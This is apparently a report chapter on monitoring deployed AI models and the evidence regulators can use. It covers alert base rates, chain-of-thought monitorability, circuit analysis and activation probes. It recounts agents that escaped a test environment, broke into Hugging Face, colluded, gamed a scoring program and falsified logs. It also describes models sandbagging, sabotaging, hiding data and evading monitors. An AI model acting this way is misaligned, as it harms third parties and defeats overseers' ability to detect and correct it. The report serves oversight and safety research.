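Monitoring a popular model means finding a few serious sessions among millions of harmless ones. Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them are serious, such as one where it helps attack a power grid. If a monitor catches 95 percent of serious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, it will flag an average of 9.5 serious sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones a day, so only about one alert in 1,050 will be real.

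If each alert takes half an hour to review, the provider needs about 5,000 hours of review a day. With six hours of review per shift, that requires more than 800 reviewers every day. Each would handle 12 alerts a shift and see a real one about once every 88 shifts. A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand alerts in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too, even if it is real.

A second check can reduce the number of alerts. Suppose it examines only the flagged sessions and keeps 90 percent of the true alerts and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves about 8.6 true alerts and 100 false ones a day. Reviewing these 109 alerts takes 54 hours, which nine reviewers can handle. About one alert in 13 is real, so each reviewer sees a real one almost every day. However, the provider misses about 1.4 serious sessions a day instead of 0.5.

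These figures assume that the second check judges false alerts independently of the first. If both monitors are versions of the same language model and read the same chain of thought, both may wrongly flag a novelist's bomb plot. If the second check keeps half of the false alerts, about 5,000 remain, and the provider needs more than 400 reviewers instead of nine. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model did to other software. A probe that reads activations is another candidate.

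Shared misses make no difference in this arrangement, because the second check never reads the sessions the first one missed. They matter if both checks read every session and either can raise an alert. Both would then miss a serious session once every 20 days if their misses are independent, but every other day if the second check misses everything the first does. Running both checks on every session would also produce about 110,000 alerts a day, because the second check has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

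The provider needs test cases staged by its staff to measure the detection rate, because serious sessions are too rare to measure it by sampling ordinary traffic. Reviewers of a random 1 percent sample would have to read 100,000 sessions a day, and the sample would contain a serious one only every ten days on average. If the monitor catches 190 out of 200 staged cases, the true rate for cases like these is probably between 91 and 97 percent. It could be far lower for attacks that the staff didn't think of.

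A monitor like this scans ten million private sessions to find ten. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run, and that the law on query monitoring lags behind the technology. The provider can reduce the intrusion by having software scan every session but storing only those it flags. However, the provider then loses the records of sessions the monitor missed, which investigators may want most after an incident.

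### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI, its staff found the agents through a security alert on 19 July and linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later.

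External records were enough to establish what had happened and who was responsible. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by correlating signals from its security systems, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), shows that the company then recovered about 17,600 actions by matching the agents' logs on an outside computing service with its own platform logs. When the two companies compared their findings, the same stolen credentials and outside account appeared in both investigations.

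OpenAI also had transcripts, the full records of what each agent read, wrote and did, including its chain of thought. These helped to explain why the agents acted. A server log shows that an agent used someone else's credentials, but not whether it knew that it shouldn't. One agent wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and continued. Others called the activity unethical and stayed out of it. Many had already found the answer to their task but kept going because they believed that the test's scoring program also checked how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

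The best evidence for a root cause came from counting cases across many transcripts. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. This strongly suggests that seemingly impossible tasks led to the behaviour, whatever any single agent wrote about its motives.

OpenAI then ran monitors over millions of saved transcripts and found that agents had shared data without permission more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. It could do this because it had kept the transcripts, and because they came from tests and training. Keeping millions of customers' sessions for the same purpose would be much harder to justify under privacy law.

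Transcripts can also mislead. Some agents tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a second-hand account, reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Both statements may be true, because an intact log can contain a false output. Investigators should check important entries against records the agent couldn't write to, such as the logs of the server it contacted.

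METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour independently. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication and spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating.

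Only three people carried out the investigation, working at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the report's opening in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so the account of May and June relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

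OpenAI already monitored chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that OpenAI's current monitoring system "would have caught" the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because hundreds of agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and a monitor had to catch only one of them.

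This is still a company's retrospective test of its own monitor, and the evidence supports only "probably would have". For its review of the incident, OpenAI had used hindsight to make the monitor better at spotting exactly these behaviours. The post gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many other alerts the security team would have received that day. The test also doesn't show how the monitor would perform on a model that reveals less in its chain of thought, as OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does.

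Someone also has to act on an alert. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff could follow that rule with a few alerts a day, but with the 10,000 in the example above, they would either pause everything or start ignoring the rule.

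Article 73 would not cover this incident, because the agents were not a high-risk system. Commitment 9 very likely does, since it includes cyberattacks and applies to a model's entire lifecycle. If OpenAI became aware of its models' role on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. Measure 3.5 covers only monitoring after release, so a signatory could leave the tests of an unreleased model unmonitored without breaching it.

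It is less clear whether the incident was reportable under California law. Nobody died or was injured, so only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply. The agents tried to deceive the automated scoring program, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The answer could therefore depend on whether fooling a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer, and the agents' written reasoning would be a large part of the evidence.

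## Using a model's written reasoning as evidence

A chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, is the easiest internal signal to use because anyone who can obtain it can read it. Davies and Bearman argue that it is useful for monitoring only while five conditions hold, and they propose that developers publish an indicator for each. They chose the indicators from 21 candidates by scoring how much each one reveals, whether outsiders can verify it and how hard it is to report. The scores rest on the judgement of two authors, who consulted about ten other researchers, so small differences in score mean little.

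| Condition | Indicator | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists and the model needs it | Outside access to raw traces and details of the model's architecture | The model reasons in its activations instead |
| People can read it | Average legibility score from 0 to 4 | The text drifts into a private shorthand |
| It matches the computation | Results of several kinds of faithfulness test | The text justifies an answer the model had already reached |
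| A monitor catches harm | Share of harmful behaviours the monitor misses | The monitor believes an innocent-sounding account |
| It adds something to watching actions | Monitor's performance with and without the trace | The trace is too thin to help |

The order matters. If the model no longer needs its chain of thought, it makes little difference how readable the text is.

### A trace the model needs

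A model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. If a task needs more computation than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in, and a monitor can read them too. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from Google DeepMind's alignment team, defends chain-of-thought monitoring for this reason. The team accepts that written reasoning is often unfaithful on easy tasks, which the model could do without it. On tasks that take a lot of reasoning, the team expects the written reasoning to be informative because the model can't get the right answer without it.

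This argument helps with some duties more than others. Planning a long cyberattack takes many steps, so a model that plans one should write some of the plan in its trace. A model can probably score a two-page CV without writing anything down, so the argument gives the regulator little reason to trust the screener's trace.

The argument also weakens as models become able to do more without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks with its reasoning switched off than earlier models could. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. But even when reasoning is on, a model that can do harmful work without written reasoning may not write down anything about that work for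 a monitor to read.

Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, and an outsider can't determine it by reading traces. The first indicator therefore includes details of the architecture as well as access to the traces. Researchers at Redwood Research have proposed that developers also report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. If outsiders verified the figure, a regulator could use it to compare two models whose designs are secret.

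### Readability and faithfulness

Even a reasoning trace that the model needs can drift from ordinary language. Davies and Bearman cite tests by Schoen and colleagues in which leading models used words in ways people found unnatural. A recent OpenAI report on misaligned agents included plain-language versions beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because many readers couldn't have followed the original.

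A developer measures legibility by having a language model rate traces from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), after checking the model's ratings against those of human readers. A high score shows only that a person can follow the text. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user asked which official had the nickname "masked man on the white horse" and told the model, Astra, to think about anything else. Astra filled its trace with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The trace is legible but contains nothing about how Astra found the answer.

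A model's written reasoning can fail to match its computation in three ways, and each needs its own test. One is that the model can settle on an answer first and then write reasons for it. To detect this, a developer adds a hint to a question, checks whether the hint changes the answer, and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Producing the tokens may also help the model even if the words have little to do with what it computes, because each token gives it another pass through its layers. To test whether the answer depends on the words, the developer can edit or cut the trace and see whether the answer changes as it should.

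Finally, the model may hide information in its choice or order of words, which researchers call steganography. To test for this, the developer rewords the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader couldn't see.

Hint tests shaped the early debate by showing that a plausible trace could leave out a hint that had influenced the answer (Turpin et al., 2023; Chen et al., 2025). The Google DeepMind team recalls that the prevailing opinion was then that chains of thought were unfaithful and therefore useless. The team considers this wrong because such omissions tend to occur on easy tasks. The models in those experiments are also out of date, so a provider can't use their omission rates to estimate the rate for its current model. The test is still useful, and the engineer who deletes the gap from the applicant's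 CV is running a version of it.

OpenAI also tests how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request, which it calls controllability. Each test combines a problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 percent.

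A model that can do this on request won't necessarily do it unasked, but Davies and Bearman think the ability is probably necessary for a model to disguise its reasoning deliberately. An investigator could assume with some confidence that GPT-5.5 couldn't disguise a trace of that length, but needs another reason to trust one from Astra. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the main danger is harmful work that takes little reasoning.

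### Detection and uplift

A monitor can miss harm even when the trace is readable and faithful. It may be too weak to understand what it reads, or it may collude with the model it is supposed to watch. Davies and Bearman also describe a failure in which the monitor accepts the model's own argument that its actions are allowed, citing Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, add that monitors usually read a session only after it has ended, when the harm may already have occurred, and that sessions can run to millions of tokens.

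OpenAI measures detection with a set of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. The model under test performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The suite contains three kinds of question:

- Did a planted change, such as a hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, for example which theorems did it use in a proof?
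- Does the result have a certain property, such as code that cheats to pass its tests?

OpenAI compares the monitor's answers with labels from a grader. According to the system card, Guan and colleagues found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and that monitors with access to the trace did much better than those given only the actions.

The card summarises performance in a score called g-mean², which is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0. A monitor with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate scores 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, and so does one with a 95 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, the first monitor raises 495 false alarms and the second would raise 990, so a regulator can't tell from the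 score how many people the provider needs to review the alerts.

The last indicator, uplift, comes from comparing monitors with different access. OpenAI gave one monitor only the chain of thought, another only the actions and outputs, and a third everything. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its chain of thought, but easier to monitor from its actions. The monitor with full access generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

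Most of the decline came from short or empty traces. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, but it remained on some tasks. In health questions that included a patient's opinion, for example, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its trace looked independent of that opinion. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint.

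The better result for actions is less reassuring than it seems. In one task, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document. Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. OpenAI concluded that Astra was no less intent on hiding the violation, but was worse at it.

Investigators can often catch highly destructive behaviour from a model's actions alone. Its written reasoning is more useful when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. A model that deliberately does badly on a safety test gives the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the ability, and only its reasoning might reveal the difference. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately, Astra evaded even monitors designed to detect this. Written reasoning may therefore fail in one of the cases where investigators need it most.

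OpenAI also instructed Astra to sabotage its systems during an ordinary coding task and to hide this from the monitors. Astra was much better than Sol at evading the monitor that read only the chain of thought. It almost never evaded a monitor with full access, but OpenAI had tuned that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's production system pages the security team only for the most urgent alerts, and Astra's sabotage sometimes did not trigger one.

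Reasoning traces can also show how far to trust a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence that Astra is well aligned. A regulator who saw only Astra's actions would not have had this reason to discount the results.

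### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

An incomplete trace can still reveal misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to lead it beyond its task, Astra considered the task's limits in its trace every time, yet often went on to attack targets outside them. An investigator can use such a trace as evidence that the model had taken the limits into account, even if the trace leaves out much of the computation. But mentioning them would be a poor warning sign, because Astra did so in these runs whether or not it crossed the limits.

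*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the distinction in two case studies. In the first, the open model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with identifying a flaw and removed it while the model worked. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. The result is some evidence that the stated reasoning reflects a real part of the computation, but it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

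They then used three OpenAI models as a jury to label each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer, but gave the right label in only 42 percent of cases. Labelling every analysis correct would have been right in 53 percent. In one case, all three jurors accepted DeepSeek-14B's false claim that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. The overflow can't happen because the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

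Two human experts agreed moderately well on the same material, so the task was feasible. The jury's failure therefore does not show that the traces were unfaithful. A provider that responded to a result like this by making its model write longer traces would be trying to fix the wrong part of the system. The study is weaker evidence about catching misconduct, because the jury was judging technical quality.

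In the second study, the researchers told the model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint led the model to choose the wrong answer on 112 of 398 questions. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 selected cases into 11 where the hint had changed the answer and 11 where it had not. But seven attempts to locate a specific mechanism inside the model failed. Although 73 percent of the traces mentioned the expert, the researchers couldn't establish that these mentions reflected how the hint had worked.

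The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it appears. With only 11 changed cases, the monitor's true detection rate could be as low as about 72 percent. And since the changed answers were all wrong and the others all right, a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well, so the experiment does not show that the monitor needed the trace.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a chain of thought should state which property they claim, which material they examined, and which links between computation, trace, answer and monitor they tested. Applied to their second study, this standard would let a university use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not show students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. The software company could likewise claim that its monitor for the screener detects mentions of age at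 a stated rate, without claiming that the trace explains the score.

### Training on the trace

A provider that finds objectionable reasoning in a trace may want to train it away. Suppose the software company penalises its model during training whenever the trace mentions a gap in employment. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the gap or by using it without mentioning it, and training that checks only the trace rewards both equally.

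Davies and Bearman cite work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI to warn that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide its intention without changing its behaviour. Skaf and colleagues found that models under similar training can also learn to encode their reasoning in innocent-looking text. After such training, a drop in suspicious reasoning is no longer evidence of better behaviour.

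In the screener's case, training might reduce mentions of the gap from 300 in 10,000 traces to 5. If deleting the gap from the CV still raises the typical score from 41 to 63, the screener is still penalising the gap, and the company has only made the traces less likely to reveal it. The company would have done better to leave the traces out of the training, test the scores directly and correct whatever made them depend on the gap.

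Outsiders can hardly check whether a developer has applied this pressure. Davies and Bearman describe it as the best-documented cause of obfuscation but give it the lowest score for external verifiability, because it happens inside a secret training process. They suggest developers publish faithfulness results from before and after the later stages of training, which would show any decline without disclosing the method.

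The trace can become less reliable for other reasons too. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that it applied no significant direct pressure to the content of the trace, and "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain the difference. It is still looking for the cause. Even if a developer promises not to train on a trace, a regulator therefore can't assume that the trace is reliable.

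### What developers disclose

All three leading developers report that monitoring has become harder. OpenAI released Astra despite disclosing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, partly because the model behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's.

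That comparison depends on the monitor, and Astra is harder to monitor, so some of the apparent improvement might be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Missed misbehaviour could explain all of it only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were less than half its rate for Sol. That seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, which are visible without the trace. Astra therefore probably behaves better than Sol, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the counts suggest.

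OpenAI also says it will not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. The card doesn't state the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class, according to Davies and Bearman. Its tests found slightly higher controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Its behavioural audits continue to find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models.

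Google DeepMind calls the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models". It still considers the model's chain of thought legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. After adjusting for the length of the chain of thought, it found Argon no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These findings can't be used to rank the three companies, because each company uses its own tests and definitions. Davies and Bearman audited the companies' disclosures on five indicators. All three companies fully disclose uplift, but none fully discloses any of the other four indicators, though each of those has been reported in some form by at least one company. A partial disclosure might cover only one kind of task, or give a summary instead of the data.

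The framework also leaves out how much of a model's activity the monitor covers. A developer could publish excellent results on every indicator and still fail to monitor the activity where a problem starts, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face incident.

### Raw traces and summaries

Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of material that people tend to lump together: activations, the raw trace, a processed version of the trace such as a summary, and the explanation a user sees. Each step away from the activations can lose information or add distortions. A summary may omit uncertainty and reversals in the trace, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The researchers examined only activations and raw traces, so they did not measure how often this happens.

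A regulator who reads only a summary of a model's reasoning could miss an important lead. Suppose a hiring model's raw trace starts with a score of 60, includes a passage on whether the applicant's employment gap should count, and ends with a score of 41. A summary might state that the model compared the applicant's experience with the job description and found a partial match. That would be true, but it would give the regulator no reason to test whether employment gaps affect scores.

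Developers have reason to keep raw traces private, because competitors could copy from them and because the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A deployer that rents a closed model will therefore usually receive a summary or no reasoning at all, but one that runs a model with public parameters can save the raw traces itself.

A national authority that investigates the screener will first ask the software company, which can't hand over the raw trace because it never had it. The AI Office is in a better position because it can demand access from the model's developer. Any authority should find out whether a document is the raw trace or a summary and, if it is a summary, who or what wrote it and whether the original still exists.

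Outside evaluators sometimes get raw reasoning traces under agreed terms. Several developers gave METR access for a pilot assessment of frontier risks, and Google DeepMind says it may grant access that is proportionate to a specific purpose. Access can be brief or incomplete. OpenAI let Apollo see Astra's chain of thought for two days of a three-day test. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

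### Monitoring and explanation

Two papers from 2025 appear to disagree about using a model's written reasoning as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the chain of thought a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. It relies on the same argument from necessity that Google DeepMind's team makes. Its authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations.

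Barez and colleagues argued that a chain of thought is not an explanation. They found that about a quarter of the papers they surveyed on chain of thought treated written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable, and that the share was higher in fields such as medicine. According to Li and colleagues, a paper that shows only a coherent trace has established that the reasoning is visible, but not that the trace is faithful or that anyone can use it to catch errors.

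The two positions are compatible, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. Korbak and colleagues are right about duties to monitor. A provider can use incomplete reasoning traces to watch for cyberattacks or look for the cause of an incident, as long as it knows how often its monitor misses harm and raises false alarms. It also has to measure these rates again for each new model, since the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol don't apply to Astra.

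Barez and colleagues are right about duties to explain, because an explanation under the GDPR has to describe the procedure actually applied, and a model's reasoning trace might describe a different one in convincing detail. A bank that has refused a loan can use the trace to decide what to test, but should base its answer to the applicant on the results of those tests.

Human oversight falls between the two. If an applicant has no forklift licence according to the screener's trace, but her CV lists one, the recruiter has good reason to distrust the score. A sensible trace doesn't justify accepting a score, though, because the model may have written the trace to fit the score.

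The same applies to a provider that offers traces with no mention of an unlawful factor as proof that its system ignores that factor. Suppose age affects one score in 20, and the trace mentions it in a fifth of those cases. Then only 1 percent of traces mention age, and an auditor who reads 100 traces has about a 37 percent chance of finding no mention of it.

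## Using a model's activations as evidence

A provider that can't rely on what its model writes can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A model has activations whether or not it writes a chain of thought, and it can't omit a step from them as it can from its text. But someone has to interpret the numbers, and the interpretation can be wrong even when the numbers are correct.

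A provider could use activations to explain in its documentation how the model reaches its results. It could also use them to monitor the model for a state such as deception, without having to explain how that state arises. The evidence is better for monitoring than for explanation, though weaker than the headline results suggest.

### How researchers find a circuit

Many studies of circuits use GPT-2 small and a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle to" and should continue with "Mary".

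The analyst runs this sentence, records each component's activations, and measures the model's success, such as by how much higher it scores "Mary" than "John". Suppose the difference is 3 points. The analyst then runs a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the bottle, so the right answer is "John" and the difference falls to −3.

The analyst then uses activation patching, which means running the corrupted sentence again but replacing one component's activations with those from the original sentence. If the measure rises from −3 to 1, the patch has restored 4 of the 6 lost points, and the component probably carries information about who gave the bottle. The analyst repeats this for the other components, or for the connections between them, and keeps the parts with the largest effects.

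Last, the analyst checks the proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and seeing whether the model still picks the right name. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* adds that each part of the circuit should be necessary, so removing any one should make the circuit a worse match for the full model.

The analyst must choose how to corrupt the sentence (by swapping the names or inserting new ones) and how to switch off a component (by setting its activations to zero or to their average). *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that a different measure of success can change which components seem important, and that corrupted sentences can produce activations unlike those in normal use. The paper describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but differences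 in method had made their results impossible to compare.

### How often defensible analyses disagree

Mahale measured how such choices would affect a provider that files technical documentation under Annex IV. The study varied seven of them: the discovery method, how parts were switched off, the type of corrupted sentence, the measure of success, the threshold for the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selected the test sentences. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run.

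The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven discovery methods crashed on the software library's own standard task. That left 15,840, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement that a provider might file, producing nine different statements in all. Each one specifies whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed (small, medium or large).

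| Main layers | Size | Share of analyses | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Distributed | 0.4109 | 0.1688 |
| Late | Sparse | 0.2848 | 0.0811 |
| Late | Moderate | 0.0869 | 0.0076 |
| Late | Distributed | 0.0647 | 0.0042 |
| Early | Sparse | 0.0631 | 0.0040 |
| Middle | Moderate | 0.0374 | 0.0014 |
| Middle | Sparse | 0.0356 | 0.0013 |
| Middle | Distributed | 0.0119 | 0.0001 |
| Early | Moderate | 0.0048 | 0.0000 |

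If two analysts each pick one of these analyses at random, the chance that both get the first statement is 0.4109 × 0.4109, or 0.1688. The squares for all nine statements add up to 0.2685, the chance that both get the same statement. The chance that they disagree is therefore 1 − 0.2685, or 0.7315. Mahale reports 73.2 percent, slightly more, because the study never pairs an analysis with itself.

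Of the two most common statements, one attributes the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task.

Standardising only one of the choices would help only a little. The measure of success matters most, and standardising it still leaves disagreement in 59.4 percent of pairs. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the size of the circuits. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the figure fell to 27.1 percent, and those pairs still differed on where in the model the behaviour arises.

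Two results count against the idea that the circuits were different descriptions of one mechanism. The median pair shared only 4 percent of its connections, and knowing which sentences one circuit got right gave almost no information about which the other would get right.

The discovered circuits were still more consistent than random circuits of equal size. They led to different statements in 27.5 percent of pairs, compared with 42.3 percent for the random ones. Circuit discovery finds something about the model, but the statement a provider would write depends too much on the settings.

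This is one study by one author, on a very small model and a single task. It lost more than half of its analyses because no circuit met the threshold. One measure of success lost almost none and another lost 78 percent, so the first supplied about half of the statements instead of the planned quarter, and the 73.2 percent figure reflects that mix. Real analysts might disagree less often, because many would use the same few popular settings. A larger model could make agreement easier or harder. Mahale planned to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, another small model, and registered in advance what would count as a successful replication.

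### A test for evidence that is fit to file

Mahale proposes that a provider may file a statement derived from a circuit only if at least 1 − α of the analyses produce the most common statement, where α is the share of dissenting analyses the regulator will tolerate. The study sets α at 5, 10 and 20 percent, which requires shares of 95, 90 and 80 percent. The most common statement has a share of 41.1 percent, so it fails all three thresholds.

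To apply the test, the provider lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports the share. The regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, so the test is practical for an authority with few specialists.

A pass would be weaker evidence than it seems. If the most common statement has a share of exactly 80 percent, two analysts will disagree at least 32 percent of the time. At 95 percent, they will disagree about 10 percent of the time. A provider could also pass by listing only a few settings or by making its statement vague. "The model uses several of its layers" would probably reach 100 percent, but the regulator would learn nothing from it. The analyses could also all agree because they share a flaw. A regulator should therefore also ask what the statement rules out and whether an experiment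 has tested it.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, published in June 2026, suggests several such experiments: running the method on a random model to check that the explanation disappears, testing it on random or complete data instead of hand-picked examples, and confirming correlations by changing the model's activations. The paper calls for a public platform where researchers post failed replications and partial results, which they could use to develop guidelines for auditors. It also warns against trusting any audit system until people have tested it in practice. Mahale presents the criterion as an answer to this call.

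Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) are more hopeful about circuits as legal evidence. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, they argue that circuits could support audits, certification and insurance. They want developers to build models from separable parts and to keep unalterable logs that link each decision to the circuits behind it. A regulator could then check whether a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. A model built this way might well allow fewer rival explanations than GPT-2 small does, but the paper doesn't test the design. Sengupta and colleagues concede that activation patching does not yet scale to the most advanced models, and they warn of "explanation theater", meaning convincing accounts that fail under scrutiny.

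For now, a provider can more easily support a narrower claim. Suppose the software company's engineers find a pattern of activations that correlates with gaps in employment. When they suppress it, the applicant's typical score rises from 41 to 60, while suppressing random patterns of the same strength barely changes the score. This supports the claim that the pattern lowers scores on CVs like hers. The result is relevant to the regulator's case, even though it doesn't explain how the model decides.

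Deleting the gap from the CV would show much the same thing with much less work. Activations are more useful when nobody can edit the input cleanly. A model might infer an applicant's age from her first name, her degree, her email provider and the software she lists. Removing all of these would produce a very odd CV. Engineers could instead leave the CV unchanged and suppress an activation pattern that tracks age, but they would still have to show that the pattern tracks age and not, say, seniority.

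### Training a probe and setting its threshold

A probe avoids many of these difficulties because it only has to sort cases correctly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers ran labelled prompts through the model and recorded the activations of a middle layer at each token. They adjusted the probe's weights until its scores separated these requests from harmless ones. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products for each token and averages the totals over the prompt.

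The developer then chooses a threshold, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above it. The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. The Google DeepMind team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and customers dislike having harmless requests blocked.

Gemini computes its activations anyway, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every prompt. The table compares the team's selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor. All the test sets differed from the data the team used to train the probe and set its threshold.

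| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
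| Missed attacks that an AI disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe detects 91 percent of plain attacks in short prompts and 58 percent of disguised ones. A provider that reported only the first figure would mislead a regulator about how well the probe works against attackers who disguise their attacks, who matter most.

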